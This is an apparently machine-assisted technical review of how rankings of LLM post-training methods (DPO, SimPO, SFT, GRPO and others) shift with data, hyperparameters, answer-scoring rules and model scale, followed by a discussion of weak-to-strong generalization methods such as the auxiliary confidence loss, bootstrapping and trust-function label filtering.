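Changing the data can move the gap between DPO and PPO as much as changing the model might. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, then trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from SafeRLHF, so that the reference model better matched the preference data, DPO rose to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe brought it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe brought it to 95.8%.

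The gap thus shrank from 44 points to about 4 with the same 7-billion-parameter model. However, the last filter also removed examples that taught the model to be helpful, so DPO's helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. PPO scored 1.69 on helpfulness without any of these changes. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% safety, but its helpfulness stayed low, at −2.96, so whether it ranks above PPO depends on whether one ranks by safety alone.

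The amount of data can reorder methods as well. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained Qwen3-8B on different numbers of problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They compared DPO with SFT, with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which imitates the model's own correct answers, and with GRPO, which samples a group of answers and rewards those that beat the group's average. Accuracy, in percent, was:

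| Training examples | DPO | SFT | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67–71 | 44 | 52 | 49 |
| 500 | 74 | 61 | 49 | 70 |
| 7,500 | 78 | 72 | 47 | 48 |

DPO came first throughout, so choosing the top method at 100 examples gives a regret of 0 at 7,500. The other three methods reversed their order between 100 and 7,500 examples, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0 across all four. A team that had ruled out DPO and chosen the best remaining method at 100 examples would have picked RFT, which scored 25 points below SFT at 7,500.

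A plausible explanation for GRPO's fall from 70% to 48% is that the model learned nothing from many of its groups of answers. This happens when every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, because none beats the average. With groups of eight, it happens less than 1% of the time on problems the model has a 50% chance of solving, but about 66% of the time when the chance is 5%. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane argue that longer training left GRPO mostly with problems it rarely solved.

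The table has no error bars, and the paper describes a held-out test of only 100 problems, so the one-point difference between GRPO and RFT at 7,500 examples means little. That test measures whether the model gives a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. If the table reports results from this test, DPO has an advantage, because it trains a model to do almost exactly that.

When Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane flipped 5% of the preference labels, the margin between preferred and rejected answers fell from 1,041 to 114 under DPO but stayed roughly stable under IPO. This suggests that noisier data could change how the two methods rank, but the experiment measured margins, which the researchers found to be a poor guide to accuracy on another mathematics benchmark.

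### How much of the ranking survives equal tuning

Papers that introduce a variant of DPO often report that it beats the others. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight of these direct methods using the same training stages and search over settings, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method.

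Adding a separate SFT stage or tuning β changed some results a great deal. ORPO originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage. In that form, it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark with an AI judge, compared with 23.4% for DPO. With a separate SFT stage, ORPO scored 24.1%. Tuning β raised the score of another method, ASFT, by 43.4 points on a summarization task. After tuning, seven of the eight methods on that task had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and 500 test examples are barely enough to distinguish them.

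The largest remaining difference was between two groups of methods. Pairwise methods, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, train on the difference between the two answers' scores. Pointwise methods push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, and the four pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. If the eight methods were ranked at random, the pairwise methods would take the top four places only once in 70 times. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on Mistral 7B. The best individual method differed between the two models, with ORPO best overall on Llama and IPO and SimPO leading different benchmarks on Mistral.

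ORPO's results in another study illustrate the risk of using default settings. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, running most methods with the settings from each method's original paper. On a test of instruction following, ORPO came last on all three models, scoring 9 to 22 points below DPO and also below plain SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues used different models and benchmarks, so tuning may not fully explain why ORPO's results differ between the two studies.

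These results make it hard to recommend a single winner. SimPO led DPO in most of these comparisons, but by 0.3 to 2.0 points on the three models Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane tested, and by 2.5 points on ArenaHard with Llama 3.1 8B, where the confidence intervals overlapped. DPO beat SimPO when Gorbatovski and colleagues cut the SFT data to 3% of its full size, although they had chosen each method's settings with the full dataset, which could have disadvantaged some methods more than others. In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi ask why SimPO outperforms DPO, as if that were settled, but their practical guide bases its advice on a user's constraints, which fits this evidence better than one overall ranking.

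Model size may also determine whether the methods perform differently. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no clear difference between pairwise and pointwise methods on Llama 3.2 3B, although the same data separated them at 8 billion parameters. They suggest that pointwise methods use some of a model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly. A small model has too little capacity for either approach to do well on a hard task, while a large model has enough for both to do well on an easy one. If so, the gap should open as models grow and close again once the task becomes easy for them. In their mathematics experiments with Qwen 2.5, pairwise methods matched or beat pointwise ones at 7 and 14 billion parameters, but the experiments did not include sizes at which the gap might close. The reversal in Li's Qwen 2.5 study was a much sharper change over a similar range of sizes.

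## A study of eight training algorithms whose ranking reversed at 7 billion parameters

Li's 2026 study is the most direct test so far of how post-training methods scale. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. Among the offline methods, SimPO rose from last at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, while SFT fell from first to last. SimPO's rise depends on how a program reads the models' answers, but SFT's fall does not. Model size may not have caused either change, because Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models differently.

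### The design and the headline result

Li started from Qwen's Instruct models, which already follow instructions, because most practitioners start there. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the developer had already trained these models with DPO on about 150,000 pairs, partly on mathematics, and then with GRPO. Li trained them further on GSM8K problems, with synthetic preference pairs for the methods that need them. The study used oxRL, Li's own training framework, to run eight algorithms:

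| Algorithm | Type | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Offline | Imitates correct worked solutions |
| DPO | Offline | Makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model |
| IPO | Offline | Works like DPO but aims for a fixed margin between the two answers |
| KTO | Offline | Learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs |
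| SimPO | Offline | Compares the two answers' average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and asks for a minimum margin |
| SGRPO | Online | A form of GRPO that samples four answers per problem and limits each update token by token |
| GSPO | Online | Works like SGRPO but applies the limit to the answer as a whole |
| CISPO | Online | Caps the weight of each token's update |

Accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, was as follows. A dash means that Li did not train that combination.

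| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | – | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

Li calls this a complete inversion, which is nearly right. Of the ten pairs of offline methods, only IPO and KTO keep their order between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so Kendall's tau is −0.8. Someone who picked SFT as the best offline method at 1.5 billion would have a regret of 9.4 points at 7 billion. The four offline methods tested at 3 billion rank in the same order as at 1.5 billion, so the whole reversal happens between 3 and 7 billion. Each 7-billion figure effectively comes from a single run, because a bug made repeated runs identical and Li reran only smaller models after fixing it.

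A milder reversal occurred between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. SGRPO scored 32.5% at the smaller size, slightly behind SFT and DPO at 34.0%, but led every other method at the larger size. Li explains that the larger model produces enough correct solutions to learn from, which fits the Code Llama results, where reinforcement learning helped larger models more. This reversal also involves no change to LoRA, but the gap at 0.5 billion parameters is small enough to be chance.

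The other two online algorithms did badly. At 1.5 billion parameters, GSPO scored 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%, so SimPO was last only among the offline methods. CISPO had been one of the better choices in Khatri and colleagues' much longer runs. In Li's runs, its updates hit their limit 73–85% of the time, and a measure of drift from the starting model became numerically undefined. I think CISPO's 5.2% reflects a failed run and isn't evidence about the algorithm.

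### Two ways of reading an answer

GSM8K's reference solutions end with a marker, four hash signs, followed by the final number. Strict scoring counts an answer only if the model writes this marker before it. Flexible scoring takes the last number in the output, whatever surrounds it. The scores above are strict, but Li also reports flexible ones:

| | 1.5 billion, strict | 1.5 billion, flexible | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
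|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter columns come from runs before the bug fix, so SimPO scores about 5 points higher here than in the first table. The ranking at that size is the same under both scoring rules. At 7 billion parameters, DPO ranks first under flexible scoring and SimPO ranks fourth, less than a point ahead of SFT, and tau rises from −0.8 to −0.2. SFT still scores below all four preference methods and DPO still overtakes IPO and KTO, but SimPO no longer overtakes DPO, IPO or KTO.

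Li uses the gap between the two scores to explain the reversal. Li argues that 7-billion-parameter models are capable enough that the remaining differences come mostly from formatting, and that SimPO learns the format best because no reference model constrains it. But good formatting cannot be the full explanation, because both rules extract the same number when a model writes the marker and the answer and then stops. SimPO's strict score can exceed its flexible score only if another number sometimes follows a correct marked answer. A gap of 4.9 points means this happened on at least 64 of the 1,319 test problems.

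*vSkipper* (2026), a paper on making models run faster, describes a case of this kind. Its modified model wrote "Confidence: 95%" after a marked answer of 594, so the flexible scoring rule extracted 95 as the answer. The strict rule failed to extract about a fifth of the original model's answers. As a result, the modified model scored 5.5 points below the original under flexible scoring and 5.3 points above it under strict scoring.

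Flexible scoring probably understates SimPO at 7 billion parameters in the same way, while strict scoring understates SFT. *vSkipper* and *zip2zip++* (2026) both deal with this by reading the marked answer if there is one and the last number otherwise. In *zip2zip++*, one model had scored 49% under the last-number rule alone and 66% under the strict rule. Under the combined rule, SimPO would score at least 85.8% and DPO roughly 85% or more, so it is unclear from Li's totals which would come first. As a rough substitute for the combined rule, each method can be given the higher of its two scores. This puts SimPO back in first place by 0.8 points, about 11 problems, and returns tau to −0.8.

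*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports from its own audit of GSM8K scoring that the last number in a response can be an intermediate result or an unrelated figure, so the difference between the two scores does not measure how much of the error comes from formatting.

A scoring rule can also produce an apparent effect of scale. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) rescored the outputs of models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests in other subjects disappeared when one program read both models' answers wherever they appeared. Before this training, the models mostly gave their answers in a sentence. Training taught them to put the answers in a box, where the original scoring programs looked first. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different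 recipe, only about 2% of the gain disappeared. Comparing the two sizes with the original programs would therefore confuse a change in ability with a change in where models write their answers. With only one larger pair, the study cannot show whether size or recipe caused the difference.

### The 50 points attributed to scale

Li ranks design decisions by how much they matter and puts model scale first, at about 50 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the choice of loss function. Formatting can distort such figures. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring, because on about 690 of the 1,319 problems the last number it wrote was correct but the strict rule gave it no credit. This 52-point gap between scoring rules, measured on one model, is about as large as the effect Li attributes to scale.

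The developer's own scores for the same models, from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, rise much more smoothly:

| Untrained model | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, strict | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Developer | 49.6 | 73.2 | 86.7 | 91.6 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the developer's scores rise by 42 points and Li's by 56, so scale matters a great deal over the full range. But more than half of the developer's gain comes between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Between 3 and 7 billion, where the ranking reverses, the developer's scores rise by only 5 points, while Li's strict scores jump by 65. By the developer's measure, the 3 and 7 billion parameter models therefore differ little in their ability to solve these problems.

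It is also unclear from the 3-billion-parameter results whether training helped. SFT raised the strict score from 10.7% to 18.0% in the original run but lowered the flexible score from 62.9% to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further. Effect persistence therefore fails at 3 billion parameters under flexible scoring for every method with a reported score.

The best trained 7-billion-parameter model scores 85.8%, below the 91.6% its developer reports for the model before that training. Different prompts may explain the gap. It suggests that some of the gains in Li's tables come from recovering performance that the test setup had hidden. Methods could differ in how well they do that without differing in how well they teach mathematics.

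### What else changed at 7 billion parameters

Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7 billion parameters. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, which limits how far a model can move from its starting point. This could favour SimPO in particular, because SimPO has no reference model to limit that movement. The documentation for oxRL gives LoRA as the default for models of this size because it lets people with limited hardware train them.

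Li responds with a control experiment that trained three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters, and concludes that scale, not LoRA, drove the reversal. Li calls this a two-by-two design, but every 7-billion-parameter model used LoRA, so there are no full fine-tuning runs at that size. The control can therefore show how LoRA affects the ranking only at 3 billion parameters, and the effect might differ at 7 billion. The control also used the size at which scoring is least reliable.

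The learning rate is a second problem. Li used 0.000001 for every algorithm at every size. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who introduced SimPO, found that the best learning rate differed between preference methods and greatly affected the results. For SimPO alone, their chosen rates ranged from 0.0000003 to 0.000001 across four setups with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Li's rate is at the top of that range, so it is reasonable for the preference methods, but it looks low for SFT. Meng and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for SFT, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used one 6 times higher, though both were training base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

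A low learning rate may matter more with LoRA, which practitioners usually run at a higher rate than full fine-tuning. SFT improved the 7-billion-parameter model's strict score by only 0.6 points, which would be expected if the model had barely trained. SFT's fall to last place at that size could therefore be partly due to poor hyperparameter tuning.

SimPO's settings were further from the recommended ones. Its loss for a pair of answers is

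SimPO loss = −log σ( β (a_w − a_l) − γ )

where a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers. The difference between them has to reach γ/β before the pair meets the target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, while Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred answer meets the target when its tokens are on average about 1.6 times as probable as those of the rejected answer. With Li's values, they have to be about 148 times as probable.

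As a result, SimPO gives almost as much weight to pairs that the model already tells apart. A pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(γ − β(a_w − a_l)). When a_w − a_l grows from 0 to 1, this weight falls by 63% with β = 2 and γ = 1, but by only 4% with Li's settings. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also finds that SimPO's results are highly sensitive to β and that a robust value is hard to choose.

Pushing this hard can hurt performance in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token. SimPO's loss, like DPO's, can fall while both answers become less likely, and Meng and colleagues suggest this is one reason preference training often lowers GSM8K scores. Another of Li's experiments, which compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters using five runs of each, is consistent with this. ORPO and DPOP had the two highest averages. ORPO includes an SFT term,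 and DPOP is designed to stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely. SimPO came last, 11.5 points below DPO, and AlphaPO, a generalization of SimPO, came second to last. ORPO also works without a reference model, so the lack of one does not by itself explain SimPO's result.

Li says that the variants ran with their published default settings, as practitioners would use them, because tuning each one would have taken too many runs. Li also argues that tuning would be unlikely to change the main finding, that no variant significantly beat DPO. That may be right, but it does not show whether SimPO came last because of poor settings. SimPO's β was also far from the published recommendation. Li used the same settings at 7 billion parameters, so the settings alone cannot explain the reversal. Something else must have changed too, such as LoRA limiting the damage.

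The training times suggest another difference between the runs. SFT took about 14 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters, 12 minutes at 3 billion and 330 minutes at 7 billion, each on one H100 GPU. If time had grown in proportion to parameters from the 3-billion run, the 7-billion run would have taken about 28 minutes. It took almost 12 times as long, and Li lists the same batch size and three passes through the data for all sizes, which does not explain the gap. The software may have been slow at 7 billion parameters. The larger models may also have seen more training examples, in which case the amount of data changed along with size. The MATH results for Qwen3-8B showed that more data alone can change the ranking of methods.

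SGRPO ranked first at 1.5 billion parameters but has no results at 3 or 7 billion because, Li explains, online runs needed two GPUs each. SimPO ranked first at 7 billion against four offline methods, so the study doesn't show whether SGRPO would have kept its lead.

### Changing the test and keeping the model

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on the harder MATH problems after training them only on GSM8K. The gap between the best and worst of five methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.54:

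| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.58 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.04 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.64 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.50 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.72 |

Half of the ten pairs changed order between GSM8K and MATH, giving a tau of 0, and SimPO rose from last to second. Li describes this as another inversion, but the 0.54-point difference on MATH is only 27 of its 5,000 problems, which is too small to establish a ranking that could be compared with the one on GSM8K. The results better support Li's other conclusion, that the choice of algorithm mattered on the task used for training and made almost no difference elsewhere.

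On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, the methods' average scores again differed little, by 0.47 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.71 at 7 billion. SimPO led on GSM8K at 7 billion but had the lowest average on these three tests at both sizes, though the gaps in the averages are too small to mean much.

These results are as much a reason for caution about the testbed as about scale when choosing an alignment method. Li's models were trained on school mathematics, not on honesty or refusing harmful requests. If the ranking barely carries over from one mathematics benchmark to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a safety test at any model size.

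### Which part of the reversal survives

SFT's fall behind DPO is the best-supported part of the reversal. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT led DPO by 5.3 points after the bug fix, and by 5.8 points under flexible scoring of the original runs. At 7 billion, it trailed DPO by 7.4 points under strict scoring and 4.7 under flexible scoring. IPO and KTO also overtook SFT under both scoring rules, by smaller margins. The regret from choosing the small-scale winner is 9.4 points under strict scoring and 4.7 under flexible scoring.

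Two other studies support DPO's lead over SFT on capable models. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six offline losses. DPO reached 93.5% on GSM8K, while SFT and similar methods reached 87–88%. DPO also beat SFT on MATH when Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane trained Qwen3-8B. Neither study varied model size, so they do not support the claim that SFT leads on small models. DPO's advantage seems to require preference data about mathematics. When Meng and colleagues trained on general chat data, almost every preference method lowered GSM8K scores in at least one setup.

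DPO also overtakes IPO and KTO under both scoring rules. But its leads at 7 billion parameters are only 1.9 to 3.6 points, and each score comes from effectively one run, so this part of the reversal could be due to chance.

SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters is unresolved because it depends on the scoring rule. Even under flexible scoring, though, it came within 4 points of the leader, whereas at 1.5 billion it trailed the next offline method by 10.4 points. Given SimPO's unusual settings, its poor result on small models may be due more to the choice of β than to the method itself.

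Li advises practitioners to check rankings at the size they will deploy and to prefer SimPO when training models of 7 billion parameters or more with LoRA. The evidence supports the first recommendation much better than the second. The ranking of the small models did not predict the ranking of the large ones, though the cause may have been a combination of size, LoRA and longer training. Separating these causes would require full fine-tuning runs at 7 billion parameters with the learning rate tuned for each method. The dispute over SimPO's place could be settled without new training by rescoring the models' saved answers under the combined rule.

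## Weak-to-strong training methods as the gap between supervisor and student widens

Li's comparison varied the size of the model being trained but kept the quality of the training labels the same. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would make labeling mistakes that the system could have avoided. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem with their weak-to-strong setup, in which a small model takes the human supervisor's place and labels data for a larger one.

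The setup also produced the clearest known case of a ranking that reverses as the capability gap widens. Changing the training loss made small students slightly worse and the largest student much better.

### Three tasks and a wide range of models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

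They tested three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model names the best first move. The third was reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. This task is the closest to real alignment training, and it used the private data behind ChatGPT's reward models.

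With plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, students almost always beat their supervisors, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied a great deal:

| Task | Typical PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% across the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more across small gaps | Falls |
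| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays roughly flat |

On language tasks, PGR also rises with the size of the supervisor. So widening the gap raises PGR if the student gets stronger, but lowers it if the supervisor gets weaker. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) kept the student fixed on an image task and varied how long they trained the supervisor's final layer. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

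A student can have a lower PGR than another and still perform better. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the same supervisor taught two students. The stronger student scored 64.2% and the weaker one 60.7%, but the stronger one had the lower PGR (41.5% against 57.8%) because its ceiling was 11 points higher. On chess, however, some students taught by a much weaker supervisor got worse in absolute terms, solving fewer puzzles than the same model had solved without fine-tuning.

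### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning trains the student to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues added a term, the auxiliary confidence loss, that also trains the student towards its own current answers:

loss = (1 − α) CE(f, f_weak) + α CE(f, f_hard)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_weak is the supervisor's probability, and f_hard is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from their target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

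The loss is equivalent to training on a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own rounded answer. Suppose the student gives yes a probability of 0.9, which rounds to 1, and the supervisor gives it 0.2. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.2. With α = 0.5 the target becomes 0.6, and with α = 0.75 it becomes 0.8. Once α reaches 0.5, the target can no longer fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's rounded answer, so the supervisor's label can make the student less sure about that example but no longer pulls it to the opposite answer. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels dominate at the beginning.

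The rounding threshold is set so that half the examples in each batch count as yes. This relies on the datasets having equal numbers of yes and no answers, and it is practical only for classification with few categories.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, but with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR across the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Rejecting it after testing small students would have led to a regret of about 55 points of PGR at the largest gap between supervisor and student.

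The ranking may reverse because the extra term in the confidence loss reinforces the student's answers whether they are right or wrong. A student that knows little more than its supervisor will often be wrong when they disagree, while a much stronger student will usually be right. Consistent with this, students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. The confidence loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. Across large gaps, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

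Burns and colleagues let α, the weight on the student's own answers, rise to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for all others, so the jump at the largest gap may reflect the heavier weight as well as the stronger student. They tuned their methods only on smaller models and held out the full GPT-4, so they are unlikely to have picked 0.75 to fit the GPT-4 results. Still, only a run with the same α at every size would show how much of the jump comes from the gap.

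In the same experiments, Burns and colleagues also tried putting a few examples labelled by the supervisor into the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The ranking reversed here too, with prompting doing worse than plain fine-tuning for small students but matching or beating it for the largest ones. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better than prompting. The researchers suspect that prompting benefited because the models had seen similar questions during pretraining, which might not be true of the tasks that matter for superhuman systems.

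### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

If PGR is high across small gaps and low across large ones, crossing a large gap in several small steps may help. In bootstrapping, the weak model labels data for a slightly stronger model, which then labels fresh data for an even stronger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess with two intermediate models. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept improving where plain fine-tuning had levelled off.

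In preliminary tests, bootstrapping gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. This would be expected if bootstrapping works by avoiding large gaps, since PGR did not fall on either task as the student grew. A different method raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points. It first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. Each of the three tasks therefore had a different best method.

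Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, retested bootstrapping on chess puzzles with Qwen3 models, starting from a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters. They also tried it with a filter that keeps only the weak labels most likely to be correct. The percentage of puzzles solved was:

| Training labels | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, directly from the 0.6-billion model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
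| Unfiltered, through a chain of models | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered, directly from the 0.6-billion model | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered, through a chain of models | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Bootstrapping helped at every size, but without the filter its advantage did not grow with the student, although it had for Burns. This is probably because plain fine-tuning did not fall further behind training on correct labels as the student grew. It achieved 96%, 74%, 91% and 96% of the gain from correct labels as the student went from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. (Unlike PGR, this measure starts from the untrained student's performance instead of the supervisor's.) The decline on chess that motivated bootstrapping may therefore be specific to the GPT-4 family or to how Burns trained those models. With the filter, the advantage of bootstrapping grew from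 1.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 4.1 at 14 billion, perhaps because each model in the chain passed on fewer mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) tested bootstrapping on text and images. Bootstrapping did worse than plain fine-tuning in six of seven text experiments and on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark where plain fine-tuning already recovered about 61% of the gap. It helped on all three image datasets where the supervisor had learned from a different kind of data than the student, raising the average share of the gap recovered from less than 2% with plain fine-tuning to about 7%.

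### Whether the confidence loss kept its lead

The confidence loss has not consistently ranked first in tests on open models, but none of those tests reproduces the gap between supervisor and student at which it did best in Burns et al.

EleutherAI had Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. The confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 language datasets, but neither of two statistical tests of the typical improvement reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, the confidence loss would win on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. It therefore probably helps on most datasets like these, but by small amounts, and a few larger failures make its average benefit uncertain.

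Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared two gaps by giving the same student, Qwen with 14 billion parameters, either GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as its supervisor. Accuracy on three of the datasets Burns used, in percent, was:

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, plain fine-tuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
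| Student, confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 1.8B supervisor | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Student, plain fine-tuning | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Student, confidence loss | 89.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |

On SciQ and CosmosQA, the confidence loss helped more at the wider gap, as Burns found. On BoolQ, it gained 1.7 points at the narrow gap but lost 3.7 at the wide one, where the student ended up worse than its supervisor. With plain fine-tuning, the student had beaten GPT-2 by only one point on BoolQ, so the loss had little advantage to reinforce. If that explanation is right, the benefit depends on how much more capable the student is than its supervisor at the particular task, and model size is only a rough guide to that.

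The text experiments by Jeon and colleagues are less favourable to the confidence loss. It trailed plain fine-tuning in six of seven, though never by more than 0.6 points, whereas it led by 1.4 points on ImageNet. The two methods tied in the seventh text experiment, which had the widest gap, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 70-billion-parameter medical model. That supervisor answered only 25.7% of the medical questions correctly, and the student reached just 36.4% even when trained on correct labels, which left little room for the methods to differ.

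Results from very small models agree with Burns's finding for small students. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) used supervisors of 14 and 70 million parameters and students of 410 million and 1 billion. Performance tended to worsen as the confidence term got more weight. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement with a low weight of α = 0.2. Replacing the standard cross-entropy with a reversed version, which swaps the roles of prediction and target, consistently improved results.

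EleutherAI points out that the Burns study also found little effect from the confidence loss at gaps like the one between EleutherAI's two models. EleutherAI estimates that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so its models, with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, would differ in compute by a factor of about 250. The models in the Burns study differed by a factor of up to ten million. The open-model results are good evidence that the confidence loss is unreliable across moderate gaps, but they neither confirm nor refute the jump to nearly 80%.

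### Methods that select which labels to use

Much recent work tries to remove the supervisor's mistakes before training. Burns had little success with a simple version that kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when about 60% of the labels were correct but stopped helping once around 70 to 80% were correct, so its value depended on how weak the supervisor was.

The filter that Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose is a small neural network, which they call a trust function. It reads the supervisor's internal activity and estimates whether each label is correct. They compared it with other ways of choosing the same number of weak labels, keeping the supervisor fixed at 1 billion parameters while the student grew. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks with OLMo2 models, in percent, was:

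| How they chose the labels | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust function | 50.5 | 73.7 | 80.9 |
| Supervisor's confidence, with worked examples | 50.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Agreement between two supervisors | 49.2 | 70.9 | 76.7 |
| Supervisor's confidence | 49.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| At random | 49.0 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| Separate reward model | 46.1 | 68.8 | 78.4 |

The trust function came first at all three sizes, so choosing the small-scale winner gives zero regret. The reward model went from last place with the two smaller students to second with the largest. Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, 5 of the 15 pairs of methods changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.33. In the Qwen3 family, the reward model again came last with every student except the largest, where it rose to third but beat random selection by only 0.1 points.

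The ranking also reversed in chess, where choosing the wrong method mattered more. Selecting puzzles by the supervisor's confidence was the best method for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, 1.5 points ahead of the trust function. At 14 billion parameters, it was 6.6 points behind the trust function and slightly worse than random selection. The trust function also led at 1.7 and 8 billion, so the result at 4 billion may have been a fluke, but it would still have misled anyone who tested only that size.

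One reason such rankings change may be that some methods work partly by making the training data easier, an advantage that can disappear as students grow. The trust function tends to select easier puzzles, so as a control, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained students on puzzles of matching difficulty without filtering out wrong labels. These students scored 2.7 points higher than students trained on randomly selected puzzles at both 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but 1.0 lower at 8 billion and 2.2 lower at 14 billion.

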